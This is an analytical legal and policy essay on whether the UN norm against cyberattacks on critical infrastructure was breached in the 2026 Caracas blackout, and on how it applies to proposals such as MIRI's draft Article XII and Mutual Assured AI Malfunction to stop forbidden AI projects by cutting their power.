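The norms are meant to give governments a standard for assessing state conduct, and after the Polish attack governments made at least part of that assessment. They named the agency they held responsible and imposed penalties, and several told Russia that it had departed from norms it had accepted. But they did not explain which conduct departed from those norms, so Russia could reject the whole accusation without having to defend the sabotage of a heating plant.

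Nobody made a comparable assessment of the British incident, even though the reported outage lasted four days and the Polish turbine's was brief. The British government may have lacked proof of who was responsible. It also had reason to avoid a confrontation over a tiny generator while Iran was threatening the bases on its territory. Such restraint is compatible with the UN framework, which urges caution about attribution.

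France, by contrast, blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on 9 November for sabotaging refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets four weeks earlier, according to YAC News' *Europe's cyber sabotage outpaces its defences* (2026). Iran rejected the accusation as "baseless and one-sided". The supermarkets had thrown away food worth tens of millions of euros, so the French government could hardly have treated the attack as minor. The British government could treat the attack in Britain that way. To make an accusation under the infrastructure norm, it would have had to argue that a plant too small to fall under its own reporting rules was critical to the country.

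## The Caracas blackout of January 2026

US special forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas in the early hours of 3 January 2026. Parts of the city lost electricity during the raid. Russia had denied causing the Ukrainian blackouts, but President Donald Trump soon boasted about this one. Unnamed officials later told the New York Times that a cyber operation had cut the power. However, photographs of wrecked substations suggest that hackers caused at most some of the outage, and the norm applies only to that part.

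### What officials said

At a press conference after the raid, Trump said American "expertise" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" as the force approached the coast, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. Neither man said hackers had cut the power. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* reports that Trump later credited a "discombobulator".

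Cyber Command was no more specific. It said it was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), and referred CyberScoop's questions to the Department of War, which did not reply. Matishak's *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (2026) reports that in September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited cyber operations with the "flawless intelligence picture" that helped special forces find Maduro. Ellis did not mention the electricity supply.

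The explicit claim came from unnamed officials, who told the New York Times that a cyber operation had turned off the power and interfered with air defence radar, which let American helicopters enter undetected. According to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*, the hackers could also restore the power, and did so within minutes for most residents. The officials did not explain how. Goodin (2026), in *Why I'm withholding certainty that "precise" US cyber-op disrupted Venezuelan electricity*, noted this omission and preferred to wait for forensic evidence that independent experts could check.

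### What the wreckage shows

Videos and photographs that CyberScoop reviewed with experts show serious damage at three substations of Corpoelec, the state power company. The Panamericana and Escuela Militar sites had apparent bullet marks, destroyed equipment, blown doors and oil leaks. The third substation is in Fuerte Tiuna, a large military complex, and some footage shows fires still burning there. Airwars (2026), a watchdog that documents civilian harm in conflicts, published exact coordinates for Panamericana and Escuela Militar.

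Earl Shockley, a former grid operations engineer, identified large .50-calibre bullet holes in the substation walls. The Venezuelan government blamed missiles. The experts CyberScoop interviewed agreed that the visible damage was enough to explain the outages, and one asked why anyone planning to shoot at the substations would also need a cyberattack. Some coverage ignored this evidence. Fortune (2026), for example, attributed the blackout to an invisible manipulation of industrial control systems.

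Other details suggest a cause that operators could quickly reverse. Gary Barlet, a former US Air Force cyber officer, told Axios that the lights went off immediately, without the flickering of a rolling blackout, and that several substations had power again within two hours. He thought bombed equipment would have taken longer to restore. This is weak evidence of hacking, because a wrecked transformer also cuts power immediately and engineers can sometimes reroute electricity around it. J. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, suggested that spies or Venezuelan accomplices might have flipped switches by hand. RUSI also discusses graphite bombs, which disable a grid by short-circuiting it.

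The most plausible explanation is that the blackout had more than one cause. A cyber operation may have cut the power briefly, and gunfire or missiles may have kept it off for longer in the south of the city. Shockley described this tactic as shutting down the grid and then damaging it so that operators could not restore it quickly. The location of the longer outages fits this explanation. Panamericana supplies the Prado de María, Escuela Militar and Coche circuits, according to an energy ministry post that Airwars archived, and Corpoelec was still trying to restore power in all three areas the next day.

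There is good evidence that physical damage caused the long outages, but the claim that hackers caused the short ones rests mainly on anonymous officials. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told Axios that the answer may never come out, partly because Corpoelec might not have the data an investigation would need.

### How far the outage spread and how long it lasted

Trump's remark suggested that most of Caracas went dark. Reuters witnesses, in a report that Atlas News (2026) carried that morning, placed the outage in the south of the city, near a major military base. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan digital rights advocate, told CyberScoop that power failed in very few areas, returning within minutes in some and after a couple of hours in others. *Maduro's Gone. The Blackouts Aren't* (Bryce, 2026) cites a Sky News journalist's report of a "total blackout" on 4 January. The journalist may have been describing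 the worst-hit districts, since Corpoelec's statement that day listed areas where it had already restored service.

Reports also disagree about how long the last neighbourhoods waited for power. Goodin and SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro's capture substantiated* put it at up to three days, and SecurityWeek at up to 36 hours, though all three cite the same New York Times article. SC Media based its account on SecurityWeek's article, which now gives the shorter time. The Times probably revised its figure and SecurityWeek followed, so 36 hours is the better figure.

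Corpoelec's statement is consistent with a 36-hour outage. The American strikes came at around 2 a.m. on 3 January, so an outage of that length would have ended at around 2 p.m. on 4 January. That day, the company named more than 40 districts and neighbourhoods that still had no power. It had reason to emphasise the damage, but residents could easily have checked such a detailed list. The list does not show when power returned to the last of these areas, so it does not rule out a longer outage in a few places.

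### Why the cause matters

Paragraph 13(f) applies to "ICT activity", so it does not cover a soldier who shoots a transformer, even if this cuts power to the same neighbourhood as a cyber operation would, for the same reason and for longer. It also does not cover a graphite bomb or a bribed employee who opens a breaker by hand. If hackers opened the breakers remotely, their operation would have intentionally impaired infrastructure that serves the public. Whether it breached the norm would then depend on whether it broke international law.

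On the most plausible reconstruction, the norm would, oddly, cover the outage that lasted minutes but not the one that lasted a day and a half. A government that cared only about complying with the norm could rely more on bombing and less on hacking, which would be worse for almost everyone who depends on the grid. The norm is limited to information technology and had no need to regulate bombing, which the UN Charter and the law of war already cover.

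Security Boulevard's *The Law of Cyberwar is Pretty Discombobulated* (2026) points out that the law of war's core rules are the same whether the weapon is shrapnel, code, microwaves or "a discombobulator". A lawyer can therefore assess most of the raid without knowing what cut the power, but a diplomat who wants to cite the infrastructure norm needs some evidence of a cyber operation.

RUSI considers it almost certain that the United States already had access to Venezuelan networks for intelligence before the raid. Mark Montgomery, a retired US rear admiral, told CyberScoop that finding the cyber targets probably took months. If hackers only studied the grid to help pilots choose which substations to hit, they contributed to the blackout without damaging or impairing anything themselves, and the norm's wording does not clearly cover that kind of help.

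### The effects on civilians

Corpoelec accused the United States of intentionally depriving the population of essential services. Its statement lists the places without power but mentions no deaths or illnesses caused by the outage.

Airwars also recorded no civilian harm at the substations, but this does not establish that the outage was harmless. According to its *Methodology note* (2026), Airwars counts only deaths and injuries as civilian harm when it grades an incident, and for now it marks every attack on infrastructure alone as "no". A family that spent a day without refrigeration or a working lift would not be counted.

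The raid killed civilians. Airwars documented an airstrike on a home in Catia La Mar, on the coast near Caracas, that killed an elderly woman and injured two other people. Venezuelan officials first reported at least 80 civilian and military deaths, and the interior minister later raised the figure to at least 100. These figures don't separate out any deaths the power cut may have caused.

Venezuela's 2019 blackout shows the harm a longer and wider outage can cause there. According to RUSI, between 18 and 23 states lost power, and 26 people, including six children, reportedly died as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed decayed infrastructure and a fire that destroyed transmission lines. The 2026 outage in southern Caracas was much shorter, and the rest of the city's grid was available to help.

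### The American justification and its critics

The US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the Security Council on 5 January that the raid was a "law enforcement operation" to arrest an indicted drug trafficker, and that there was "no war against Venezuela or its people". Few delegations accepted this in the statements excerpted in Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*. Colombia, Brazil, Russia, China, Mexico and South Africa condemned the operation. France said it ran counter to the principle of not using force, while Britain reaffirmed its commitment to the UN Charter without saying whether the United States had broken it. Argentina praised Trump's decision, and Trinidad and Tobago supported American efforts against organised crime.

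The US Justice Department set out its legal reasoning before the raid in *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela*, a memorandum it released in redacted form ten days after the raid. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, interprets it as finding the raid consistent with both domestic and international law. But the memorandum's opening (2025) addresses only whether the president may order the operation "consistent with domestic law", and concludes that it would not be war "in a constitutional sense". This concerns whether the president needs approval from Congress and does not settle the United States' obligations to Venezuela under international law.

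The department's lawyers also said they had not assessed the threat from Maduro as "sufficient to justify an attack on Venezuela itself", according to the American broadcaster KEYT. Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* criticises them for not making a case under international law. It suggests they could have argued self-defence on the grounds that Maduro had backed armed groups whose drugs killed thousands of Americans. The Obama administration had also argued self-defence for drone strikes on terrorists in countries that were unwilling or unable to stop them.

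The self-defence argument is weak. Self-defence requires an armed attack, and Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela* explains that drug trafficking is not one, because people die only after traffickers bring the drugs into the country, distributors and street dealers sell them, and willing buyers take them. The Security Council had not authorised force either. The analysis concludes that the raid clearly violated Article 2(4) of the Charter and was also an unlawful intervention, because the United States removed another country's leader by coercion.

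Calling the raid an arrest does not make it lawful, because a state may not arrest people on another state's territory without its consent. In 1960 the Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann there. The US State Department's legal adviser told Congress in 1989 that such arrests have no justification in international law apart from self-defence. Later that year the United States invaded Panama to capture its ruler, Manuel Noriega, and the General Assembly condemned the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law. In that case the United States could at least claim that Panama's elected government had invited it.

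Maduro's disputed election does not change the result, because consent must come from the government that actually controls the territory. In a separate explainer, Just Security says the raid was both law enforcement and a use of force, so the official description was accurate but incomplete.

Whether a cyber operation supporting the raid breached the infrastructure norm depends mainly on whether the raid's illegality extends to it. Taken alone, a power cut of a few minutes would almost certainly not be a use of force, and governments would disagree about whether it violated sovereignty. But the officials who claimed the power cut said it helped the helicopters get in, and an operation meant to make an unlawful attack succeed is hard to treat as a separate event. If hackers did cut the power, the better view is that the United States breached the norm, although a government could still insist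 on judging each part of the operation separately.

### Whether the law of war governed the grid

Under the Geneva Conventions, an international armed conflict exists when hostilities break out between two states, whether or not they acknowledge it. The law of war could therefore apply even though the US claimed there was no war. Just Security's lawyers concluded that the bombing and the capture of Maduro crossed any conceivable threshold for such a conflict. The law of war protected the power grid from that point.

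The substation at Fuerte Tiuna is the easiest to justify as a target because it stands inside a military complex. Panamericana is harder to justify because its circuits also supply residential districts. The United States could argue that darkness protected the helicopters and hampered the Venezuelan response, which may be a definite military advantage. It would then have to show that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive. If hackers had already cut the power and could keep it off until the force left, destroying the equipment as well would need a further justification, such as stopping the defenders from restoring power by hand.

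Under the law of war, a cyber operation that opened breakers for a few minutes would be easier to justify than destroying a substation, and it might not count as an "attack". Corpoelec called the loss of power a flagrant violation of humanitarian law and cited Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. Customary law contains the same basic rules on distinction and proportionality, so the United States could not rely on non-ratification alone as a defense.

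The existence of an armed conflict complicates the norm more than it complicates the law. The United States said in 2016 that the UN norms apply in peacetime, and in January 2026 that it was not at war with Venezuela. These statements suggest that the norm applied to whatever Cyber Command did in Caracas. An American lawyer could reply that Waltz's January statement was political and that an armed conflict can exist without a war. That would help the United States avoid the norm, but the lawyer would also be conceding that the law of war bound American forces, which is difficult to reconcile with calling the operation a simple arrest.

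The timing is also uncertain. Caine described cyber effects beginning while the force was still approaching, so hackers may have acted before the first bomb fell. In that case, a government that applies the norm only in peacetime would have to decide whether peacetime ended when the operation began or when the shooting started.

### Who cited the norm

Venezuela told the Security Council that the United States had violated the Charter, the Geneva Conventions, human rights law and Maduro's immunity as head of state. The infrastructure norm does not appear in the statements Just Security published from that meeting, in Corpoelec's complaint or in Just Security's main legal analysis. At the UN cyber forum in July, Iran cited wartime cyber operations against it as a reason for new norms.

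Venezuela had little to gain from citing a voluntary norm when it could accuse the United States of bombing its capital. To cite the norm, the government would also have had to argue that hackers caused the outage, but it was blaming missiles and showing journalists wrecked substations. The failure to cite the norm is therefore weak evidence of whether Venezuela or its supporters value it.

Trump's boast matters more for the norm's future. He treated the blackout as proof of American skill, whereas Russia's denials over Ukraine were compatible with a belief that cutting another country's power is wrong. The episode therefore weakens any assumption that governments will be ashamed of such operations. But it is not a clear rejection of the norm, because the United States did not openly claim a right to cut the power by cyber means, and its public legal defence concerned the arrest.

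### The limits of a small power cut

The raid is the closest real example of a brief, local power cut used to support a limited aim. The operation took less than 30 minutes, so even a short outage could help. According to RUSI, though, success depended on disabling air defences, which the United States could have done by jamming or bombing even without a blackout. The blackout may have made the raid easier without being necessary.

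Montgomery told CyberScoop that a cyberattack is reversible and therefore temporary. This helps civilians, but it is a weakness for a military planner because the defender can also reverse the attack. A short power cut is useful if the attacker can achieve its aim before power returns. It is less useful against a target that has to stay off, such as a data centre. The attacker would then have to keep striking or destroy equipment, and the operation would no longer have the temporary effect that made it seem restrained.

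Keeping the outage local is also difficult. The damaged Panamericana substation served both a military area and ordinary neighbourhoods on shared circuits. RUSI warns that a badly maintained grid is easier to break into but harder to disrupt predictably. About 70 to 80 per cent of Venezuela's electricity comes from a single dam at Guri, and the 2019 failure spread from lines that carry its power. The 2026 outage stayed mostly in southern Caracas, but that does not show that planners could reliably contain another.

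### Healey's case for cyber pressure

Three weeks after the raid, Healey (2026), a scholar who helped create the first US military cyber command, proposed using cyber operations against Venezuela again. Trump had threatened further strikes if the new government, led by Delcy Rodríguez, did not meet American demands. In *The Case for Cyber Pressure Against Venezuela*, Healey argued that repeated disruption would be more humane than more bombing. He suggested that hackers could lock government computers until Venezuela paid, or disrupt the state oil company, ports, telecommunications and the electrical grid, if military and legal reviews found that the harm to civilians would not be disproportionate.

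The demands would have to be modest. Healey did not expect a power cut to produce free elections, since Maduro's movement had already survived an economic collapse. But the pressure might persuade the government to pay compensation for nationalised oil assets, release political prisoners or stop threatening neighbouring Guyana. American forces would stay offshore as a threat in case it refused.

Healey responded to a well-known objection from the scholars Erica and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that cyber operations rarely coerce governments because their effects are uncertain and less frightening than violence, and because a victim can fix the weakness once an attacker has used it. Healey replied that even well-defended organisations patch only half of their critical flaws within three weeks. Venezuela ranked 107th in one international index of cyber security, so hackers would probably find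 another way in. This reply answers the point about patching better than the point about fear. Healey relied on the example of criminal ransomware, but also reported that the share of affected companies that pay had fallen from 85 to 23 per cent.

Earlier American operations in Venezuela also give reason for doubt. During Trump's first term, the CIA temporarily disrupted the military's payroll system, hoping that discomfort would turn officers against Maduro. Lawfare concluded that the operations achieved their technical objectives but lacked a realistic account of how they would bring down the government. Healey's narrower demands avoid some of that problem, but they conflict with plausible deniability, which Healey lists among the advantages. A government cannot easily deny an operation while telling the victim what to do to make it stop.

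The proposal would also be harder to reconcile with the infrastructure norm than the blackout during the raid. Cutting power to force a government to change its policy closely resembles Norway's example of unlawful intervention. The United States might answer that Venezuela already owed compensation for assets it had taken unlawfully, and Just Security lists countermeasures among the peaceful ways to pursue such a claim. That argument could not support every demand on Healey's list, and it would not by itself justify harming people who depend on the grid.

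Healey conceded that the plan shared the raid's questionable legality, commercial motive and "might makes right" attitude, and admitted being uncomfortable recommending a ransomware campaign against a sovereign state. Healey argued that lethal strikes or an invasion would be worse, and that analysts have to work with decisions politicians have already made. Other governments could use the same reasoning. Healey gave the example of China, which might use limited cyber pressure to make small countries stop supporting Taiwan.

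## Proposals to stop AI projects by sabotage

Healey wanted cyber pressure to win modest concessions from Venezuela. Some AI researchers have considered sabotage for a much larger purpose, to stop a government or company from building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task). They fear that the developers would lose control of it, or that a state that kept control could dominate all the others.

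Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have drafted an international agreement that would let member states sabotage AI projects it forbids. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how rival states might threaten one another's projects without any agreement. No treaty like MIRI's is in force, and the MIRI researchers concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt one.

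### Why electricity is a target

Developers train the most advanced AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. One large data centre can therefore draw more than half as much power as part of Kyiv lost in the 2016 blackout (200 megawatts).

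A large AI data center is hard to hide because it needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. It also stops working when it loses power, so a saboteur who cannot break into the AI developer's network may find it easier to reach a substation or an electricity company's control room.

Cutting the power would not always stop an AI project. Large data centres usually have backup generators, and a government could build a separate power plant for a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers already have reactors that produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Small projects are harder to isolate because they probably share their power supply with nearby homes and businesses. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, a project with 1,000 chips would need only 1.3 megawatts.

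### The trigger in Article XII

Article XII of MIRI's draft, on "Protective Actions", permits sabotage. An early version, *Article XII*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. In November 2025 MIRI published a longer draft with a commentary on each article. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, still calls it a draft.

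Under both versions, a member state may act if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying, or is about to try, to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. The action must be necessary and proportionate, but the state does not need anyone's permission first.

The trigger is easier to meet than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The November draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would assume that anyone who exceeded this limit without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the developer's intentions. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows. MIRI's researchers set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developers train it, and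 because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same computation.

Article XII also applies to states that never joined, and the November draft keeps it in force against members that withdraw. MIRI reasons that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Members would promise not to treat a protective action as a provocation or retaliate against it. A state outside the agreement has made no such promise, so one cannot assume its consent when judging whether the action would be lawful.

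### Last resort, publicity and review

Under the article, a state should use protective actions only as a last resort, after measures such as economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could cover almost any training run that members discovered in progress. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 H100 chips would reach the limit in a little over a day, and 100,000 would reach it in under three hours. The November draft gives an accused government five days to explain itself.

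However, a project could exceed the limit without building superintelligence. MIRI deliberately left a margin of safety, which in many cases would give members time to demand an inspection or impose sanctions. But Article XII does not define an emergency, so the state that wanted to act would decide whether there was enough time.

That state would have to publish a statement when it acted, or as soon as security permitted, explaining its purpose, identifying its targets, and promising to stop once stated conditions were met. Russia denied causing the Ukrainian blackouts, but a state that cut a data centre's power under Article XII would have to admit it and defend the decision.

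The action must end when the agreement's technical body certifies that the forbidden work has stopped, when the violator has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. Members may not use the action as a pretext for seizing territory, changing a government or extracting resources.

Afterwards, the agreement's Executive Council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. In the November draft, the council can respond to abuse by calling for sanctions or recommending protective actions against the state responsible. But its first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. The version on the book's website required the council to report to a conference of the member states. MIRI left this requirement out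 of the November draft, which removes one of the few ways other members could learn how the two powers had judged their own conduct.

### "Subject to mission requirements"

Article XII gives four examples of protective actions: sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chips, taking military action against AI hardware, and physically disabling facilities or assets "directly enabling AI development". It does not mention power stations or grids, but two of these examples might cover them.

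The November draft defines AI hardware to include "power supplies", along with networking and cooling equipment. It lists these as examples of "computer hardware", so "power supplies" most naturally means the equipment that feeds electricity to the chips inside a data centre, rather than a public power station. The draft's reference to assets that directly enable AI development is broader, and an attacker could argue that it covers a substation supplying the site.

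The article also requires members to minimise collateral harm, "including to civilians and essential services, wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Electricity is an essential service, so a state that could disable the chips without disrupting the grid should do so. But a state that decided only a blackout would work could say that the mission required one.

The clause sets no upper limit on the harm. The separate proportionality requirement might provide one, but the draft does not explain how to weigh a blackout against the danger of superintelligence. MIRI's researchers think that danger includes human extinction, and almost any blackout would seem proportionate next to that.

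The clause is nearly identical in the two versions, but members "shall minimize" the harm in *Article XII* on the book's website and "minimize" it in the November draft. The difference is probably stylistic, because the November draft also uses the present tense for its central ban on developing superintelligence. A lawyer could still argue that the later wording is weaker, since treaty drafters normally use "shall" to create an obligation. MIRI's summary is more misleading, because it describes a duty to minimise collateral harm and leaves out both exceptions.

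MIRI's researchers probably did not have large blackouts in mind. They write in the November commentary that states could likely shut down data centres without much collateral damage, which is one reason they did not require operators to build them away from cities. Two of their precedents for Article XII, the Stuxnet software that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, targeted the disputed programme rather than a public service.

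They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. If a cheating member's chips were all registered, the switches would make an attack on the grid unnecessary. The switches would not help against hidden chips or a state outside the agreement, where an attacker would have the strongest reason to consider a blackout. MIRI could remove the doubt by forbidding attacks on equipment that also supplies the public.

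### The no-first-use pledge

MIRI's researchers sketch six stages by which the United States and China might reach an agreement and eventually develop superintelligence safely. They call the sequence hypothetical and do not recommend it as a plan. In the first stage, the two governments would declare a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, health care networks and election systems. MIRI's summary omits the words "first use" and describes a broader commitment not to use AI for such attacks.

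The pledge resembles the infrastructure norm but omits its reference to international law, so a government that had made the pledge could not excuse an AI-driven attack on a foreign grid by arguing that the attack was lawful. The pledge is otherwise narrower than the norm, because it covers only AI-driven attacks and apparently lets a state respond to one such attack with another.

Whether the pledge is compatible with Article XII depends on how a state stops the forbidden project. A cyber operation against the chips inside a data centre would probably comply with both, unless the target state had designated the data centre as critical infrastructure. An AI-driven attack on the public grid would break the pledge, even if the other side had violated the training limit, because training a model is not a cyberattack. But the pledge would not prevent a state from bombing a power plant on that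 grid, which would probably do the public more harm than the cyberattack.

Article XII contains no exception to the earlier pledge, and the draft does not provide for the pledge to lapse. MIRI could reply that the full agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage and would replace the pledge. But it makes more sense to read Article XII and the pledge together, so that members could sabotage a forbidden AI project, but not through AI-driven attacks on a public grid. This reading would still allow attacks by human hackers, which will be difficult to distinguish from AI-driven attacks as hackers rely more on AI.

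### Mutual sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) have proposed an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that wanted to dominate the world through AI would hold back because it would expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeded. They think this situation already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.

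"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) depends only on states recognising how vulnerable they are to one another, not on "lengthy treaty negotiations". It dismisses a voluntary pause in AI development because governments could not verify it and armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid. It gives agreements a supporting role, such as understandings not to fortify data centres and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

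*Superintelligence Strategy* gives an example of an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, followed by covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and physical attacks on the same targets. The top of the ladder is broader conflict, including threats to assets unrelated to AI. The main text lists "nearby power plants" as possible targets of overt cyberattacks, alongside the systems that cool the chips.

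A power plant near a data centre may also supply the public. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss how an attack on the plant would affect its other customers in their chapter on deterrence. They recommend building data centres in remote places so that an attack would not endanger cities. This protects cities better against missiles than against blackouts, since a remote plant can feed a grid that serves them. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that power grids are fragile and that terrorists using AI could burn out transformers that take years to replace. A state attacking a power plant could cause similar damage.

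Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare their work to Cold War analysis of nuclear deterrence, which did not amount to advocating nuclear war. The comparison is partly fair, because they want the threat of sabotage to make sabotage unnecessary. But they also recommend that states improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, including their cooling and power systems. Preparing such attacks could require the kind of hidden access that the United States condemned in the Volt Typhoon case.

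### Would the threat work?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers accept that mutual sabotage may be the default, but say it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and was able to sabotage them. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt that these conditions would last. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field.

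They expect developers to protect important projects much better in future, partly by using AI to repair flaws in their own software. If cyberattacks stopped working, the threat of sabotage would depend on missiles. A government that wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous model in a particular data centre might then fire at it and risk a nuclear war. They also note that cyberattacks have rarely had a severe effect, even in wars involving strong cyber powers. The brief Ukrainian blackouts are consistent with this. Better security at AI companies could also make power plants more attractive targets if electricity companies improved their defences more slowly.

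Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for a wider war. They also argue that no state could fully protect a large project, since an underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This argument is a reasonable answer to the claim that deterrence would fail, but it is less reassuring about escalation because it relies partly on missiles to keep large projects vulnerable.

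Another criticism is that sabotage could only delay AI progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train dangerous models without huge data centres. Cutting the power would then be less useful, because developers could spread the work across many ordinary buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades either, but they hope states would use the time to develop inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a delay could be valuable, but cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained AI race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

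They prefer international cooperation, backed by verification and strong enforcement, but acknowledge that few concrete enforcement proposals exist. MIRI's Article XII is one, but its most severe measures are cyber and military attacks much like those on the MAIM ladder, so it would share some of the same risks even if members used them only as a last resort.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a RAND working paper on the risks of preventive attack and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney whose title predicts that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks US AI infrastructure.

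That recommendation is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which is safest if the target of sabotage does not retaliate. A government that had promised to punish attacks on its AI infrastructure would find it harder not to retaliate, even if the attacker said it was preventing a catastrophe. The agenda also calls for a public policy that is deliberately less specific than the classified one, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to know exactly what to expect.

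### The missing UN norm

MIRI's researchers do not mention the infrastructure norm anywhere in Article XII, their commentary on it or the summary. They rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention the norm in their chapter on deterrence, where their main comparisons are with nuclear strategy and Cold War arms control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's critique of that strategy covers whether deterrence would work and what it would risk, and does not raise the norm.

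The omission is easier to understand in MIRI's case, because Article XII does not name power plants as targets and is part of a draft binding agreement that could set its own rules. Hendrycks and colleagues do name power plants and propose no treaty that might justify attacking them. Their strategy is mainly about the United States and China, both of which had experts in the group that wrote the norm in 2015.

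## Whether cutting power to a treaty-violating AI project could comply

Cutting the power to a forbidden AI project would comply with the infrastructure norm if the target fell outside the norm, or if the state cutting the power had a legal basis for the operation. A legal basis would be enough because paragraph 13(f) covers only activity contrary to a state's obligations under international law. A treaty could provide a fairly secure legal basis for operations against its own members, but most of the arguments for acting against a state that never joined are weak, and they get weaker as more of the public loses electricity.

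### Whether an AI data centre is critical infrastructure

The 2021 guidance lets each state designate the infrastructure it considers critical, though its own examples do not include data centres. In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water.

The designation covers a whole sector, though, and Britain's general definition depends on what the loss of an asset would do to essential services, national security or the working of the state. A site that holds hospital records or runs payment systems easily meets that definition, but one that only trains AI models may not, because stopping it might not interrupt any service.

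A government sheltering a forbidden project could designate the building as critical infrastructure, and the UN guidance sets no objective test that would stop it. In the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), Germany endorsed the *Tallinn Manual*'s remark that a state's own description of infrastructure as critical does not settle the matter. But Germany was discussing the plea of necessity, not the norm, and the question there is whether an interest is essential.

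Even if a state designated a data centre as critical infrastructure, the norm would not cover every power cut to it. Switching off a data centre normally impairs it without damaging it, and the impairment clause concerns services to the public, which a training site does not provide. However, the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the paper that contains MIRI's draft, treats distinguishing these uses as the starting point for monitoring chips. A developer could bring a site under the norm by hosting a hospital's records beside the forbidden training run. Treaty members could prevent this by agreeing that a site loses any protection from designation once inspectors find forbidden training there.

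### Operations that need no justification

A state needs a legal justification only for conduct that would otherwise break a rule. The United States told the UN in 2021 that remote operations on computers in another country are not unlawful in themselves, especially when they have little or no effect there. Stopping a large data centre would have a considerable effect, but a government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty could still argue that an operation against one isolated site broke no rule if it involved neither force nor intervention.

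The ban on intervention protects states outside the treaty better than members, because a state that has promised not to train certain models may no longer decide that matter freely. Forcing a state that has made no such promise to abandon an AI project looks much more like intervention.

Some ways of cutting power would break no obligation. Lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats, "retorsion". The Dutch government's example in the United Nations compendium is cutting off another state's access to servers in the Netherlands, if no treaty guarantees that access. A neighbour that sells electricity to the violator could presumably stop selling it if no treaty guaranteed the supply. The norm would not apply because this would not involve hacking, although households could suffer just as much.

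### Consent given in the treaty

In 2001 the International Law Commission completed its articles on state responsibility. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments regard many of them as customary law. Articles 20 to 25 list six circumstances that prevent an act from being wrongful. The four relevant here are consent, self-defence, countermeasures and necessity.

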